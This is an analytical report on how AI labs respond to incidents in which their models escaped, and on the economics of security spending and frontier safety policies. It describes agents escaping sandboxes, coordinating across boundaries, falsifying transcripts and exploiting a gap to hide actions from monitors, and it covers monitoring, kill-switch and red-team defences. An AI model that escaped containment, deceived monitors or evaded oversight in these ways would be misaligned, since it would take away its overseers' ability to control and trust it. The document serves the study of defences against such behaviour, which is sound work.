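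OpenAI published this result on 29 October, but had made a similar claim in its August technical report. It said that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had by then, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. So OpenAI seems to have had most of this benefit within about six weeks of the attack.

Business Today's account of the test does not mention whether OpenAI tuned the monitors on the July records. If engineers adjusted the system until it caught the July attack, the replay reveals little about whether the system would catch a different one. Even if they never used the records directly, they knew what had happened when they designed the monitors. For example, they knew that agents might leave messages for one another and try to mislead whoever read their transcripts.

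A better test would use incidents that the designers had not seen. Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which is a reason for caution. OpenAI's replay covers only one attack, which was unusually large and conspicuous. A monitor that detects hundreds of agents working together might not detect a single agent quietly using a stolen password. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the replay.

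A replay also can't show how people would have responded to the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI let its tests continue after the alert of 27 June. An earlier alert in July would have prevented the attack only if somebody had then stopped the agents.

In response, OpenAI now gives the responsible teams 30 minutes to establish that an alarm is false when monitoring reports a likely breach of an important security boundary. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Teams following this rule would have paused the agents in the replay about an hour after their escape, at least 29 hours before the breach.

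This rule takes few resources compared with the monitoring and may be just as important. But under it, each false alarm that staff cannot explain in time will interrupt someone's work. If that happens often, staff will feel pressure to find innocent explanations quickly.

In November OpenAI added a faster way to carry out such decisions. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central system that can cut off a research job's access to its model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If the system breaks down, no research job can use a model until the system is working again. OpenAI has accepted the risk of occasionally losing research time so that a failure cannot leave models running with no way to stop them.

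### The escape of 20 September

The September incident was an unplanned test of OpenAI's new defences. During a training run, a model used the DNS mistake to reach the live internet. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

This is good evidence for the monitoring. Transformer noted in August that the unwanted behaviour in every incident known by then had taken at least several days to detect, and sometimes weeks or months. In July, the alarm that exposed the agents came eleven days after they returned to the internet. OpenAI's detection in September was about a thousand times faster than that. One case can't establish a typical speed, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The model also used a different route from the one in the July attack, so the monitors could detect more than a repeat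 of that attack.

The same incident counts against the containment. OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its research environments, including a two-week pause in training. It had said its new network controls were designed so that one compromised job or service would not be enough to reach the internet, but one wrong setting apparently was enough. OpenAI had said in August that it was still putting some of the controls in place, so perhaps they did not yet cover this part of the network. Even so, a competitor should not assume that two months of work will make its own sandboxes secure.

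Monitoring and containment also prevent different kinds of harm. An alert after 15 minutes can stop an attack that takes days to develop, as the one on Hugging Face did. But an alert comes too late if a model posts a password or a user's file online in the first minute, so the sandbox has to block the post.

The September alert also doesn't show how often OpenAI's monitors catch escapes, because the escapes they miss may never become public. If the monitors had caught one escape and missed three others, outsiders would have seen the same announcement. To learn the rate, OpenAI would have to stage escapes and count how many its monitors detected.

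OpenAI did something close to this during the 11-day pause, when it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them leave sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. They also found ways to communicate across boundaries that should have kept them apart. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses before it resumed training.

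More reassuringly, The Tribune reports that OpenAI found no trivially easy way for agents to get online undetected by its monitors. Although routes that take some effort may still exist, the exercise supports the impression from September that capable models could get out but had more difficulty doing so undetected.

OpenAI has since barred live internet access in the training of its frontier models. Amar Ujala's *ओपनएआई ने फिर शुरू की अपने मॉडल की ट्रेनिंग* adds that the company has set aside a large amount of computing power to attack its own defences continuously, and uses the results to help decide whether training may proceed. The ban also has a drawback, since a model that needs practice with websites will presumably have to use copies or simulations. But it covers all live internet access during training, not just the one setting that failed. Staff can therefore treat any outside connection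 from a training run as a fault, without first working out whether it was part of the task.

The testing also helped people outside OpenAI. It exposed a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much popular web software uses. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the code in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but released a new version only after OpenAI told them about the danger. OpenAI has also used the wider review of its records to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations benefit from the spending even if OpenAI never has another serious incident.

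### Have outsiders confirmed the repairs?

Most of the evidence that the hardening worked comes from OpenAI, which designed the monitors, ran the replay and reported the result. The company has admitted embarrassing failures, which makes its account more believable, but it also has an interest in showing that training can safely continue. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, credited OpenAI with improving its security but said that its August report "makes the case against self-monitoring better than we ever could".

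METR and Redwood Research provide a partial outside check. On 22 October they reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it actually used, but they had not verified the patches.

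That finding seriously limits what we can conclude from the replay and the September results. A monitor can only raise an alarm about activity that reaches it. In the July attack, agents had already tried to falsify their transcripts, so it is reasonable to expect that some future agents would use such a gap if they found it. A company that copies OpenAI's monitoring should therefore pay someone to try to hide activity from the monitor. This would cost far less than another training pause and could show whether the 20% overhead provides real protection.

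Monitoring can also fail simply because it doesn't cover some of a company's work. OpenAI acknowledged in October that the July attack began in internal hacking tests where it had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. It had concentrated them on the work it considered riskiest. The first improvement for those tests required only extending existing monitoring to more of the company's work. A competitor can look for the same gap in a few days by listing every place where its models can run code and checking which ones it monitors.

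### Hospitals and public companies

AI companies have been hardening their systems against their own models for only a few months. Other industries have a longer record of security spending before and after breaches, and researchers have used it to study whether acting early is worth the cost.

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compares security investments that US healthcare organisations made before they had a security failure (proactive) with those they made afterwards (reactive). It uses a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how a factor such as early spending changes the chance that an organisation with no failure so far will have one at any given time.

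Organisations that invested proactively failed less often, and their spending was more cost-effective than reactive spending. The benefit was weaker where organisations invested under outside regulatory pressure, so Kwon and Johnson concluded that voluntary early investment does more good than forced investment. One plausible explanation is that an organisation acting voluntarily chooses the defence it most needs, while one under pressure buys whatever will satisfy the regulator.

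By this definition, an AI company that hardens its systems after a competitor's incident is investing proactively, since it has not had a failure of its own. The study therefore gives some support to acting early. But if alarming headlines push managers to be seen doing something quickly, the investment may be more like one demanded by a regulator than a voluntary one. The lesson for an AI company would be to use a competitor's incident report as a prompt to assess its own weaknesses, and to act early on what it finds.

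The study can't prove that early spending caused the lower failure rate. A well-run hospital may spend early and also train its staff better, in which case the training explains some of the difference. Hospitals also mostly face familiar threats to patient records, and security firms have sold products to counter these for years. An AI company that wants to contain its own models has fewer tested products to choose from, so more of its early spending may go on defences that don't work.

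*The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance* (Ashraf, 2022) found that companies that had not had a data breach themselves tended to strengthen their internal controls after breaches at similar firms. Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to check its own operations and records.

So Anthropic's reaction to OpenAI's disclosure fits a pattern that existed before frontier AI. Ashraf's result is some evidence that companies don't ignore reports of breaches. But stronger controls may not reduce break-ins, and companies might copy one another's responses whether or not those responses are worth the money. Each company still has to work out which controls would address its own weaknesses and how much delay to accept to get them.

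## How can a company decide when its threats are uncertain?

A company can judge whether extra security is worth buying by comparing its cost with the loss it is likely to prevent. This section uses one example throughout, with invented numbers. Suppose a company reads that a competitor's models escaped from a test environment and attacked another business. It could rebuild its own test environment for $10 million. It thinks a similar attack by its own models would cost it $200 million, and that the rebuild would prevent half that loss on average.

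The company should harden when

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance that the threat applies to the company and strikes within the next year, r is the share of the loss that hardening averts, L is the loss, and C is the cost of hardening. In the example r × L is $100 million, so hardening pays if p is above 10% ($10 million ÷ $100 million).

A company that knows this break-even point doesn't need to estimate p exactly. If one engineer puts the chance at 15% and another at 40%, they don't need to resolve the difference, because both figures favour the rebuild. If they put it at 5% and 15%, they need more information, because the break-even point lies between their estimates.

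The answer is just as sensitive to r, which people may question less. If the rebuild would avert only 20% of the loss, the break-even p rises to 25%. OpenAI's repairs after July did not prevent the September escape, so a company that copies another's repairs should be wary of assuming a high r.

### What a report does to the odds

Before the report appeared, the company estimated p at 5%, which was too low to justify the rebuild. It can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much the report should change that estimate.

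How much a report should change the company's estimate of the threat depends on how often such a report would appear if the company faced a real threat, and how often it would appear if it didn't. Suppose these rates are 80% and 20%. Among 1,000 companies in the same position, 50 would face a real threat, and 40 of those would see the report. 190 of the other 950 would also see it. So 40 of the 230 companies that see the report, or about 17%, face a real threat, and the company should strengthen its security.

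Now suppose newspapers cover every rumour about rogue models, so a company that faces no real threat still sees such a report 50% of the time. Then 475 of the 950 companies that face no threat would see one. Of the 515 companies that see a report, only 40, or about 8%, face a real threat, so the company should not harden its security.

The decision depends on the ratio between the two rates. The first report is four times as likely to appear if the threat is real as if it is not, and the second is only 1.6 times as likely. If the company starts with a 5% probability that the threat is real, it needs a ratio of about 2.1 to reach the break-even point.

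Weak reports can add up if they are independent. Two independent reports, each with a ratio of 1.6, would raise p from 5% to about 12%, enough to justify the rebuild. But if the second report repeats the first, p stays at about 8%, and a company that counted both would spend $10 million by mistake. The Illinois water pump story looked well supported because later reports repeated the first one.

Nobody can look these rates up, but a security team could roughly estimate them by reviewing the reports it received in the past year and counting how many turned out to concern its own systems. The details of a report also help. If it names a product that the company runs, the ratio is probably high, because most unaffected companies would not be running that product.

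### Reviewing before hardening

The company's third choice is to spend $0.5 million on a review of its test environments and past records, then harden only if the review finds that the threat is real. We assume for now that the review is always correct.

After the stronger report, doing nothing has an expected cost of $34.8 million (17.4% of $200 million). Hardening now costs $10 million and halves the expected loss, for an expected total of about $27.4 million. Reviewing first costs $0.5 million, plus a 17.4% chance of a further $110 million ($10 million for hardening and the $100 million loss that hardening can't prevent), for an expected total of about $19.6 million.

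If the company reviews first, a real attack may come before the hardening is in place. If the chance of that is d, the expected cost of reviewing first rises by $17.4 million × d, because the company would suffer the whole loss instead of half. Reviewing first is still cheaper than hardening now if d is below about 45%.

| Expected cost | After the weaker report (p about 8%) | After the stronger report (p about 17%) |
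|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $15.5m | $34.8m |
| Harden now | $17.8m | $27.4m |
| Review first, with no attack during the delay | $9.0m | $19.6m |
| Reviewing is cheapest while d is below | 84% | 45% |

d will often be far below 45%. Hardening takes time even if the company starts today, so d should count only attacks during the extra time the review adds. If a real attack is equally likely on any day of the year, a two-week review adds about 4 percentage points to d, at an expected cost of about $0.7 million. Hardening straight away would be better only if the review took more than five months.

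A cheap review is also worth doing on much weaker evidence than a rebuild. With d at 10%, the company should do nothing if p is below about 0.6%, review first if p is between about 0.6% and 48%, and harden immediately if p is higher. So on these numbers, the company should have reviewed its test environments when p was still 5%, before anyone reported an incident.

Real reviews miss things, as Anthropic's first search did in July. But if no attack succeeds during the delay, the company's review could miss almost half of real threats and still be better than hardening now. A review may also reveal a weakness without showing whether anything will exploit it, so p may not reach 0% or 100%.

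Standard methods of valuing a delay assume that uncertainty is fixed or changes only with time, so they leave out this kind of review. *Real Options Models for Proactive Uncertainty-Reducing Mitigations and Applications in Cybersecurity Investment* adapts those methods to include steps managers take to reduce the uncertainty.

### Gordon and Loeb's 37% limit

The example so far has a fixed price, but in many cases a company must also decide how much security to buy. The best-known answer comes from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). The paper proves that, for two broad families of formulas linking spending to the chance of a breach, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without the extra security.

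They assume that each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before it. The company should stop when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. In symbols, it chooses its spending z to maximise

(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

where v is the chance that an attack succeeds without the extra spending and S(z, v) is the chance that it succeeds afterwards. Gordon and Loeb's L already includes the chance that someone attacks at all.

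One of their formulas is S(z, v) = v ÷ (αz + 1), where α measures how well spending works. In their example, α is 0.00001, L is $400,000 and an attack is certain to succeed without extra spending. The first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach, which reduces the expected loss by $200,000. A second $100,000 would lower the chance only from a half to a third, reducing the expected loss by about $67,000. The best amount to spend is $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss without extra spending. Across both families of formulas, the best share can be higher, but it is always below 1/e, or about 37%.

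In the invented example, the expected loss after the stronger report is $34.8 million. The limit is therefore about $12.8 million, and the $10 million rebuild falls within it. After the weaker report, the limit is $5.7 million, so the rebuild would cost too much.

The limit and the break-even rule can lead to different decisions. If p is between 10% and about 13.6%, the rebuild is worth its price but costs more than 37% of the expected loss. This happens because the company has to buy the whole rebuild or nothing, whereas Gordon and Loeb assume it can buy security in any amount. They acknowledge that fixed costs would raise the share of the expected loss that is best to spend. Many strong controls, such as a separate network for model weights, are also all-or-nothing purchases, so the break-even rule suits them better.

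The limit also fails for some gradual spending. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson shows that when a company can remove a threat completely, or almost completely, for a finite sum, the best amount to spend can approach 50% of the expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's own conditions. It can approach 100% if he relaxes one technical condition on the smoothness of the curve. He credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, though those depart further from the original model.

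The 37% limit holds if each further dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. But in Willemson's examples the percentage grows, because the last dollars eliminate the threat. Sealing a test environment may be similar. If it has ten routes to the internet, closing nine still leaves a way out, and closing the tenth may do more good than closing all the others.

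Gordon and Loeb also leave out attackers who respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker and finds that a company may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. The Gordon–Loeb amount is too low over broad ranges of vulnerability. This result is more relevant to thieves, who may choose an easier target, than to a company's own models, which may not weigh costs in the same way.

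The original model is also static, with a constant chance of attack. A company that has just read about an attack may have reason to expect more. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to that situation.

The model's most serious limitation for an AI company is that Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend it for catastrophic losses. They also say they know of no simple procedure for finding the probabilities it requires. The 37% limit may help a company check a request for better email filters, but it is a poor guide to how much to spend on protecting its newest model weights from theft.

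Another of their results, less noticed but perhaps more useful, is that a company should not always spend the most on its most vulnerable systems, because some are too expensive to protect. With their second formula and the same α and L as before, spending is worthwhile only for systems whose vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%. If a test environment is extremely vulnerable, shutting it down may be cheaper than securing it.

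### The value of waiting

A company that expects to learn more soon may do better to wait, even when buying protection today would pay. Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed this in 2003 with a hypothetical company deciding whether to hire security consultants for a year. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) retells the example and extends it.

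The consultants charge $1 million, which the company can't get back. They will save the company either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and after one month it will know which. If it hires them now, it can expect to save $120,000 a month for 12 months, or $440,000 after the fee. If it waits a month, it will hire them only if the saving turns out to be high. That gives it a 50% chance of gaining $1.2 million (11 months at $200,000, less the fee), for an expected gain of $600,000. Waiting is worth $160,000 more than hiring now.

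Information from other companies can reverse this result. Suppose the company joins a group whose members share details of their breaches, and can then predict with 85% accuracy whether the saving will be high or low. It should hire the consultants at once if it predicts a high saving and wait if it predicts a low one. This raises the expected gain to $646,000, which is more than the company would gain by always waiting. The two strategies break even when the predictions are about 72% accurate.

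This is a good argument for acting early on a competitor's report if the report is a good guide to the company's own situation. Gordon and colleagues expect shared information to be most accurate among companies in the same industry. Frontier AI companies are alike in many ways, but the information they share may still be less than 72% accurate.

The argument for waiting depends on a low risk of serious loss during the delay. In the example, a month's delay costs at most $200,000. But if there were also a hypothetical 0.8% chance of a $20 million loss during that month that the consultants would have prevented, the expected loss would cancel the $160,000 advantage of waiting.

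Gordon and colleagues studied breaches at Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase, and found companies sharply increased their security spending right after a major breach. Target, for example, brought forward a planned investment of about $100 million in chip cards and card readers. The breaches often hurt that year's earnings but usually had little long-term financial effect. Companies that can recover like this have less to lose by waiting to invest in security than an AI company whose model weights might be stolen.

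### Learning from attacks

A company might also respond only to attacks that happen, as long as it learns from them. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) shows that this can work almost as well as planning ahead.

Their model is a repeated game. The defender divides a fixed budget among the routes an attacker might take, and spending more on a route makes it more expensive to attack. The attacker sees this division and then chooses a route. The defender starts out knowing none of the routes. After each attack, it shifts some money towards the route the attacker just used, while still taking earlier attacks into account.

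Barth and colleagues compare this learning defender with one who knows every route in advance but must commit to a single plan. As the attacks continue, the attacker's average profit against the learner approaches its profit against the best fixed plan. The learner can also do better than a planner who has misjudged what attackers want. For example, a planner who doesn't know which of ten targets is valuable and spreads the budget evenly may waste nine-tenths of it.

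The learner needs many attacks to catch up, however. With 100 possible routes, Barth and colleagues' formula guarantees that after 100 attacks, the attacker's average profit will exceed its profit against the best fixed plan by at most about 21% of the defender's budget. After 10,000 attacks, the gap is at most about 1.6% of the budget. After only a handful, the guarantee is too loose to be useful. A bank that faces card fraud every day has plenty of attacks to learn from, but an AI company may have seen its own models break out only a few times.

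The result also depends on three conditions. The company must be able to survive any single attack, because a ruined company can't use what it has learned in the next round. It must be able to move its budget freely, which is easier with engineers' time than with a purpose-built secure building. It must also notice the attacks, but Anthropic took months to notice the earliest break-ins by its models.

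Other companies' reports can make up for some of this. A company that treats a competitor's incident as a round of its own game learns from it without suffering the loss. Barth and colleagues did not model this, but it offers a way to learn about catastrophic attacks, which a company can't survive many times.

Böhme and Moore (2010) reach a similar conclusion from a model with 25 possible threats, in which the attacker always chooses the cheapest way in and the defender isn't sure which that is. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who has only one chance to invest buys 12 defences, while one who can add more later starts with nine. The second defender is attacked more often, in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%, but its return on security spending is 52.8% instead of 31.2%, because it wastes less money on defences against threats that never occur.

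When uncertainty is high, the defender who can invest only once buys no defences, because it can't tell which ones would help, while the defender who can invest in stages still buys seven at first. So uncertainty about which threat is real can be a reason to start with a few measures and add others later.

These results also assume losses that the defender can bear. In Böhme and Moore's example, an attack costs the defender $25,000 on an asset worth $1 million. They note that their model leaves out costs to the public, which could justify more protection than a company would choose for itself.

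### When nobody can estimate the chance

Sometimes a company has no basis for even a rough estimate. In the survey by Gordon and colleagues, companies of every kind had trouble estimating future losses from breaches. Chief financial officers were less confident than information chiefs that their companies could anticipate breaches or estimate the costs.

If the company has usable figures for r, L and C but not for p, it can choose the option with the smallest worst regret, a method known as minimax regret. Regret here means the difference between what an option ends up costing and what the best option would have cost if the company had known the truth. With the invented numbers, the choice looks like this:

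| Choice | Cost if the threat is real | Cost if it is not | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harden now | $110m | $10m | $10m |
| Do nothing | $200m | $0 | $90m |

If the company hardens its security and the threat isn't real, it regrets spending $10 million. If it does nothing and the threat is real, it loses $90 million more than it needed to. By this method, the company should harden.

In a table with two choices and two possible truths, minimax regret gives the same answer as assuming that p is 50%, even though it seems to avoid probabilities. It favours hardening whenever the loss averted is more than twice the cost, however unlikely the threat is. A company with good reason to think that p is about 1% would be ignoring that knowledge if it used this method. The method makes sense only for threats that the company considers plausible but can't put a number on.

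The regret from reviewing first depends on whether an attack succeeds during the delay. If no attack does, the regret is only $0.5 million, whether or not the threat is real. But if a real attack succeeds first, the company suffers the full $200 million loss and pays for both the review and the rebuild, for a regret of $100.5 million. That is more than the regret from doing nothing, so a company worried about the worst case needs some protection while it reviews.

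### How an inflated loss can justify anything

All these methods can go badly wrong if the company exaggerates L. Suppose someone argues that a break-in by the company's models could destroy the company, and puts the loss at $100 billion. If the company still assumes that the rebuild would avert half of that loss, the break-even p falls to 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Nobody can say with any confidence whether p is above or below that. By the same reasoning, the company would also approve a hundred other $10 million projects, at a total cost of $1 billion.

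People can inflate L without meaning to deceive anyone. Gordon and colleagues point out that the head of security bears responsibility for breaches, so they have more reason than the head of finance to want protection immediately. A vivid news story can have the same effect on everyone.

The company can guard against this by settling on a figure for L before a report arrives. News that a competitor's models escaped is evidence about p. Unless the news reveals a new kind of damage, the company has no reason to raise L as well.

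The company should also recalculate r whenever it changes L. If L grows because it now includes a remote catastrophe that a better test environment would hardly affect, the rebuild averts a much smaller share of the total. If it averts only 0.1% of the $100 billion, r × L is $100 million, as before, and the break-even p is 10% again.

Some losses really could be enormous, though. If a loss would end the company, comparing average costs is misleading because the company would not be around to benefit from the years in which nothing went wrong. Gordon and Loeb accept that the right amount of spending rises with a company's aversion to risk. It is better to list such losses separately and decide in advance how much protection they need than to use them to justify whatever measure a news story suggests.

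### Measures that pay under every plausible threat

A company that can't tell which of its threats is most likely can start with measures that would help against all of them. Barth and colleagues recommend monitoring to detect and analyse attacks, and a security team that can change its defences quickly. The table shows how some measures of this kind would help against the three main threats to an AI company.

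| Measure | Theft of weights | Misuse by customers | The company's own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete logs that nobody can alter | Show who reached the weights | Show which accounts misused the model | Show what agents did during a test |
| Authority for on-call staff to cut off access | Stops copying in progress | Suspends an account | Stops a test or training run |
| Cancelling old passwords and keys | Leaves thieves fewer ways in | Leaves fewer accounts to hijack | Leaves agents fewer passwords to find |

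Such measures can be worthwhile even if no single threat would justify them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the three threats has a 5% chance of occurring within a year and would cost the company $200 million. A measure that reduces the expected loss from each threat by 10% would save $1 million a year per threat, or $3 million in total. It would be worth buying for $2 million a year, but not if it protected against only one of the threats.

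### Temporary controls with a review date

For the more expensive measures, a company can impose a temporary control while it finds out more. In the invented example, it could block internet access in its hacking tests during the two-week review. Suppose the block costs $200,000 a week in delayed work and prevents as much of the loss as the rebuild would. After the stronger report, two weeks of protection are worth about $670,000, which is more than the $400,000 they cost.

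Over a year, however, the same block would cost $10.4 million, more than the rebuild. Temporary controls can outlast the reason for them, because whoever lifts one will get the blame if something goes wrong. So when the company imposes the block, it should set a date for reconsidering it, name the person who will decide, and write down what finding would justify an extension. Without such a finding, the block should end on that date.

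Barth and colleagues advise companies to consider all past attacks but to give older ones rapidly less weight. Companies could treat incident reports the same way. If a company tightened its controls because of one incident in July and has seen nothing similar by the following spring, it should keep the tighter controls only if it has a new reason to.

On the review date, the company can use Bayes' rule again. Suppose its search of past records would have found signs of a real threat 80% of the time, and it found none. Then p falls from about 17% to about 4%. That is well below the break-even point of about 10% for both measures, so the company can drop the rebuild and lift the block.

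If its logs are so patchy that the search would have found a real threat only 40% of the time, the same clean result leaves p at about 11%. The company should then keep the block for another two weeks, fill the gaps in its logs where it can, and search again.

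## What do companies' own safety policies require?

A written safety policy can commit a company to a response before alarming news arrives. This settles part of the argument ahead of the day when people find it hardest to agree about probabilities and losses. METR introduced the idea of such policies for frontier AI in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first that September. Most of them set capability thresholds and require stronger safeguards for models that reach them.

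These policies deal fairly well with uncertainty about what a company's own model can do, but they are much less useful for judging whether a rival's incident could happen at that company.

### When a company cannot rule out a danger

Tests often fail to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company meets new legal requirements. It notes that failing some tests can rule out a dangerous ability, but passing them doesn't prove that a model has it. For example, a model that gets basic virology questions wrong is unlikely to be much help to someone building a biological weapon, while a model that gets them all right may or may not be. As models improve and start to pass these tests, a company can therefore lose its evidence that they are safe before it has evidence that they are dangerous.

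Precautionary classification means applying the stronger safeguards during that gap. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the third of its AI Safety Levels (ASL-3) without having established that the model needed it. The threshold concerned whether a model could help people with basic technical training acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a small trial described in the model's safety report, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic judged that it could no longer rule out the danger, which it had been able to do for earlier models. It added filters that checked conversations for weapons-related help in real time, and offered rewards to people who found ways past them. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including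 limits on how fast data could leave the servers holding the weights.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as "High" in biology under its own policy. The company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations in two stages and suspended accounts that broke the rules.

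In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it would plan as though new models could reach its High rating for hacking ability. Eight weeks later it gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish. It released the model with automated monitoring and a scheme that gave vetted defenders fuller access to the model's hacking abilities. Planning early probably helped OpenAI have these safeguards ready at launch.

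In the most serious case, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical hacking ability, the level above High. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had already begun using isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights during Astra's development. It now paused any Astra work that did not meet the new requirements. It also began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools, while its earlier rules had covered only training and testing. Twenty-five days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached Critical.

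The precaution was right in that case, and waiting for proof would have left Astra with weaker protection for most of August. But "cannot rule out" had less effect than in February, when it was enough for OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High. In August, OpenAI stressed that it had not classified Astra as Critical.

This difference matters because a Critical rating calls for a halt to further development under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls. The policy partly supports this milder response, because it also provides for work on safeguards to begin when a model only appears likely to cross a threshold. By 1 September OpenAI had set out the safeguards it required. Still, a company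 that finds precautions burdensome can quietly stop treating a model as dangerous and only prepare for the possibility that it is.

Classification also protects people only where the safeguards are running. Anthropic's weapons filters were off on its contractors' platforms for almost a year, starting in the month it released Opus 4. For models with High hacking ability, OpenAI's policy requires safeguards against a misaligned model in "large-scale internal deployment", but the July attack began in tests, which the company may not have counted as deployment. OpenAI had warned in its 2025 policy, fifteen months before the attack, that models able to get around sandboxes or monitoring could undermine its control over every other risk, but the policy did not clearly require safeguards during tests.

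### What triggers stronger safeguards?

The main policies differ in what they measure and in what the company must do next. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version. Meta has since published a successor to the policy listed, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

| Policy | Main trigger | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A model reaches High or Critical in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | High: security controls, plus safeguards before release where misuse is the danger. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
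| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3, February 2026 | A model reaches a threshold for weapons, sabotage or automated research | Regular public reports on the risk and the protections against it, alongside a public list of safety goals |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3, September 2025 | A model reaches a "critical capability level", with earlier tests to warn when it is close | Security matched to RAND's levels, and a review of the safety argument before release |
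| Meta's Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | A model gives significant help towards a catastrophic outcome, or would uniquely enable one | No release in the first case, no further development in the second |
| xAI's Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | A model misses a set score, for example by answering more than 1 in 20 forbidden requests | More safeguards before release |

xAI's trigger is the easiest to check, since anyone with the same test can count the answers. But a model could stay under the limit and still be dangerous in ways the test doesn't cover. OpenAI's definitions are closer to the danger itself. For hacking, High means that a model removes existing bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale. One way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, without human help. No single score can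 establish that, so people at the company have to judge it.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company staff makes that judgement and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they name, then decides, with or without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### Does a rival's incident count?

All five main triggers concern the company's own models, and none of them requires action because another company's model has broken out.

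OpenAI comes closest in its governance framework, which it promises to reassess at least every twelve months. The factors it may consider include "other incidents affecting the industry". This commitment is weak because OpenAI doesn't have to bring the assessment forward when a rival reports an incident, or strengthen any safeguard as a result. If the report appeared the day after an assessment, OpenAI could wait almost a year to consider it and still comply.

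Other clauses could cover an outside incident if someone chose to apply them. OpenAI promises to review the dangers it tracks when it learns "significant new information", and to review its safeguards when it has reasonable evidence that they aren't working. The Safety Advisory Group also has a fast track for urgent cases, such as a change in what the company understands about a model's safety. The governance framework lists regulators and the press among the sources from which OpenAI may learn of an incident.

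However, a clause about "significant new information" only helps if somebody recognises that the news is relevant. Hugging Face's notice in July did not lead OpenAI to suspect its own agents, so such a clause would not have helped.

Anthropic searched its records that month although no capability threshold required it to, so it seems to have acted on good judgement rather than a written requirement. This is some evidence that companies can manage without a formal rule, but it comes from one company's response to the most heavily publicised incident of the year. A less famous incident might get no response unless someone is responsible for reviewing it.

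### Clauses that loosen requirements

Several policies are more explicit about what happens when rivals behave badly. OpenAI may lower its own safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and the lack of comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

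The word "uniquely" gives Meta's policy a similar effect, because Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable a catastrophe that a rival's model already makes possible. Google DeepMind has written that whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on other companies adopting similar ones.

The usual argument for clauses that let a company relax its safeguards in response to a rival is that the safeguards prevent less harm once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. This is persuasive for misuse but much less so for containing a company's own models, because a rival's poor sandbox doesn't reduce the damage if OpenAI's agents also escape. OpenAI's clause applies to safeguards across a whole area of capability, such as hacking, without making this distinction. A better clause would let a company relax its misuse filters in response to a rival but not its containment.

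Anthropic's policy already had a clause of this kind before February 2026. Anthropic could lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, as long as it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. But Anthropic had also promised to pause training if it could not make its own models safe enough. Version 3 dropped that promise. Anthropic now expects to delay development only if it believes both that it leads the race by a significant margin and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

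Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic's policy adds that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In place of the pledge, the company promised to be more open about risks and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. If a rival responded to an incident by strengthening its safeguards, that last promise would require Anthropic to keep up.

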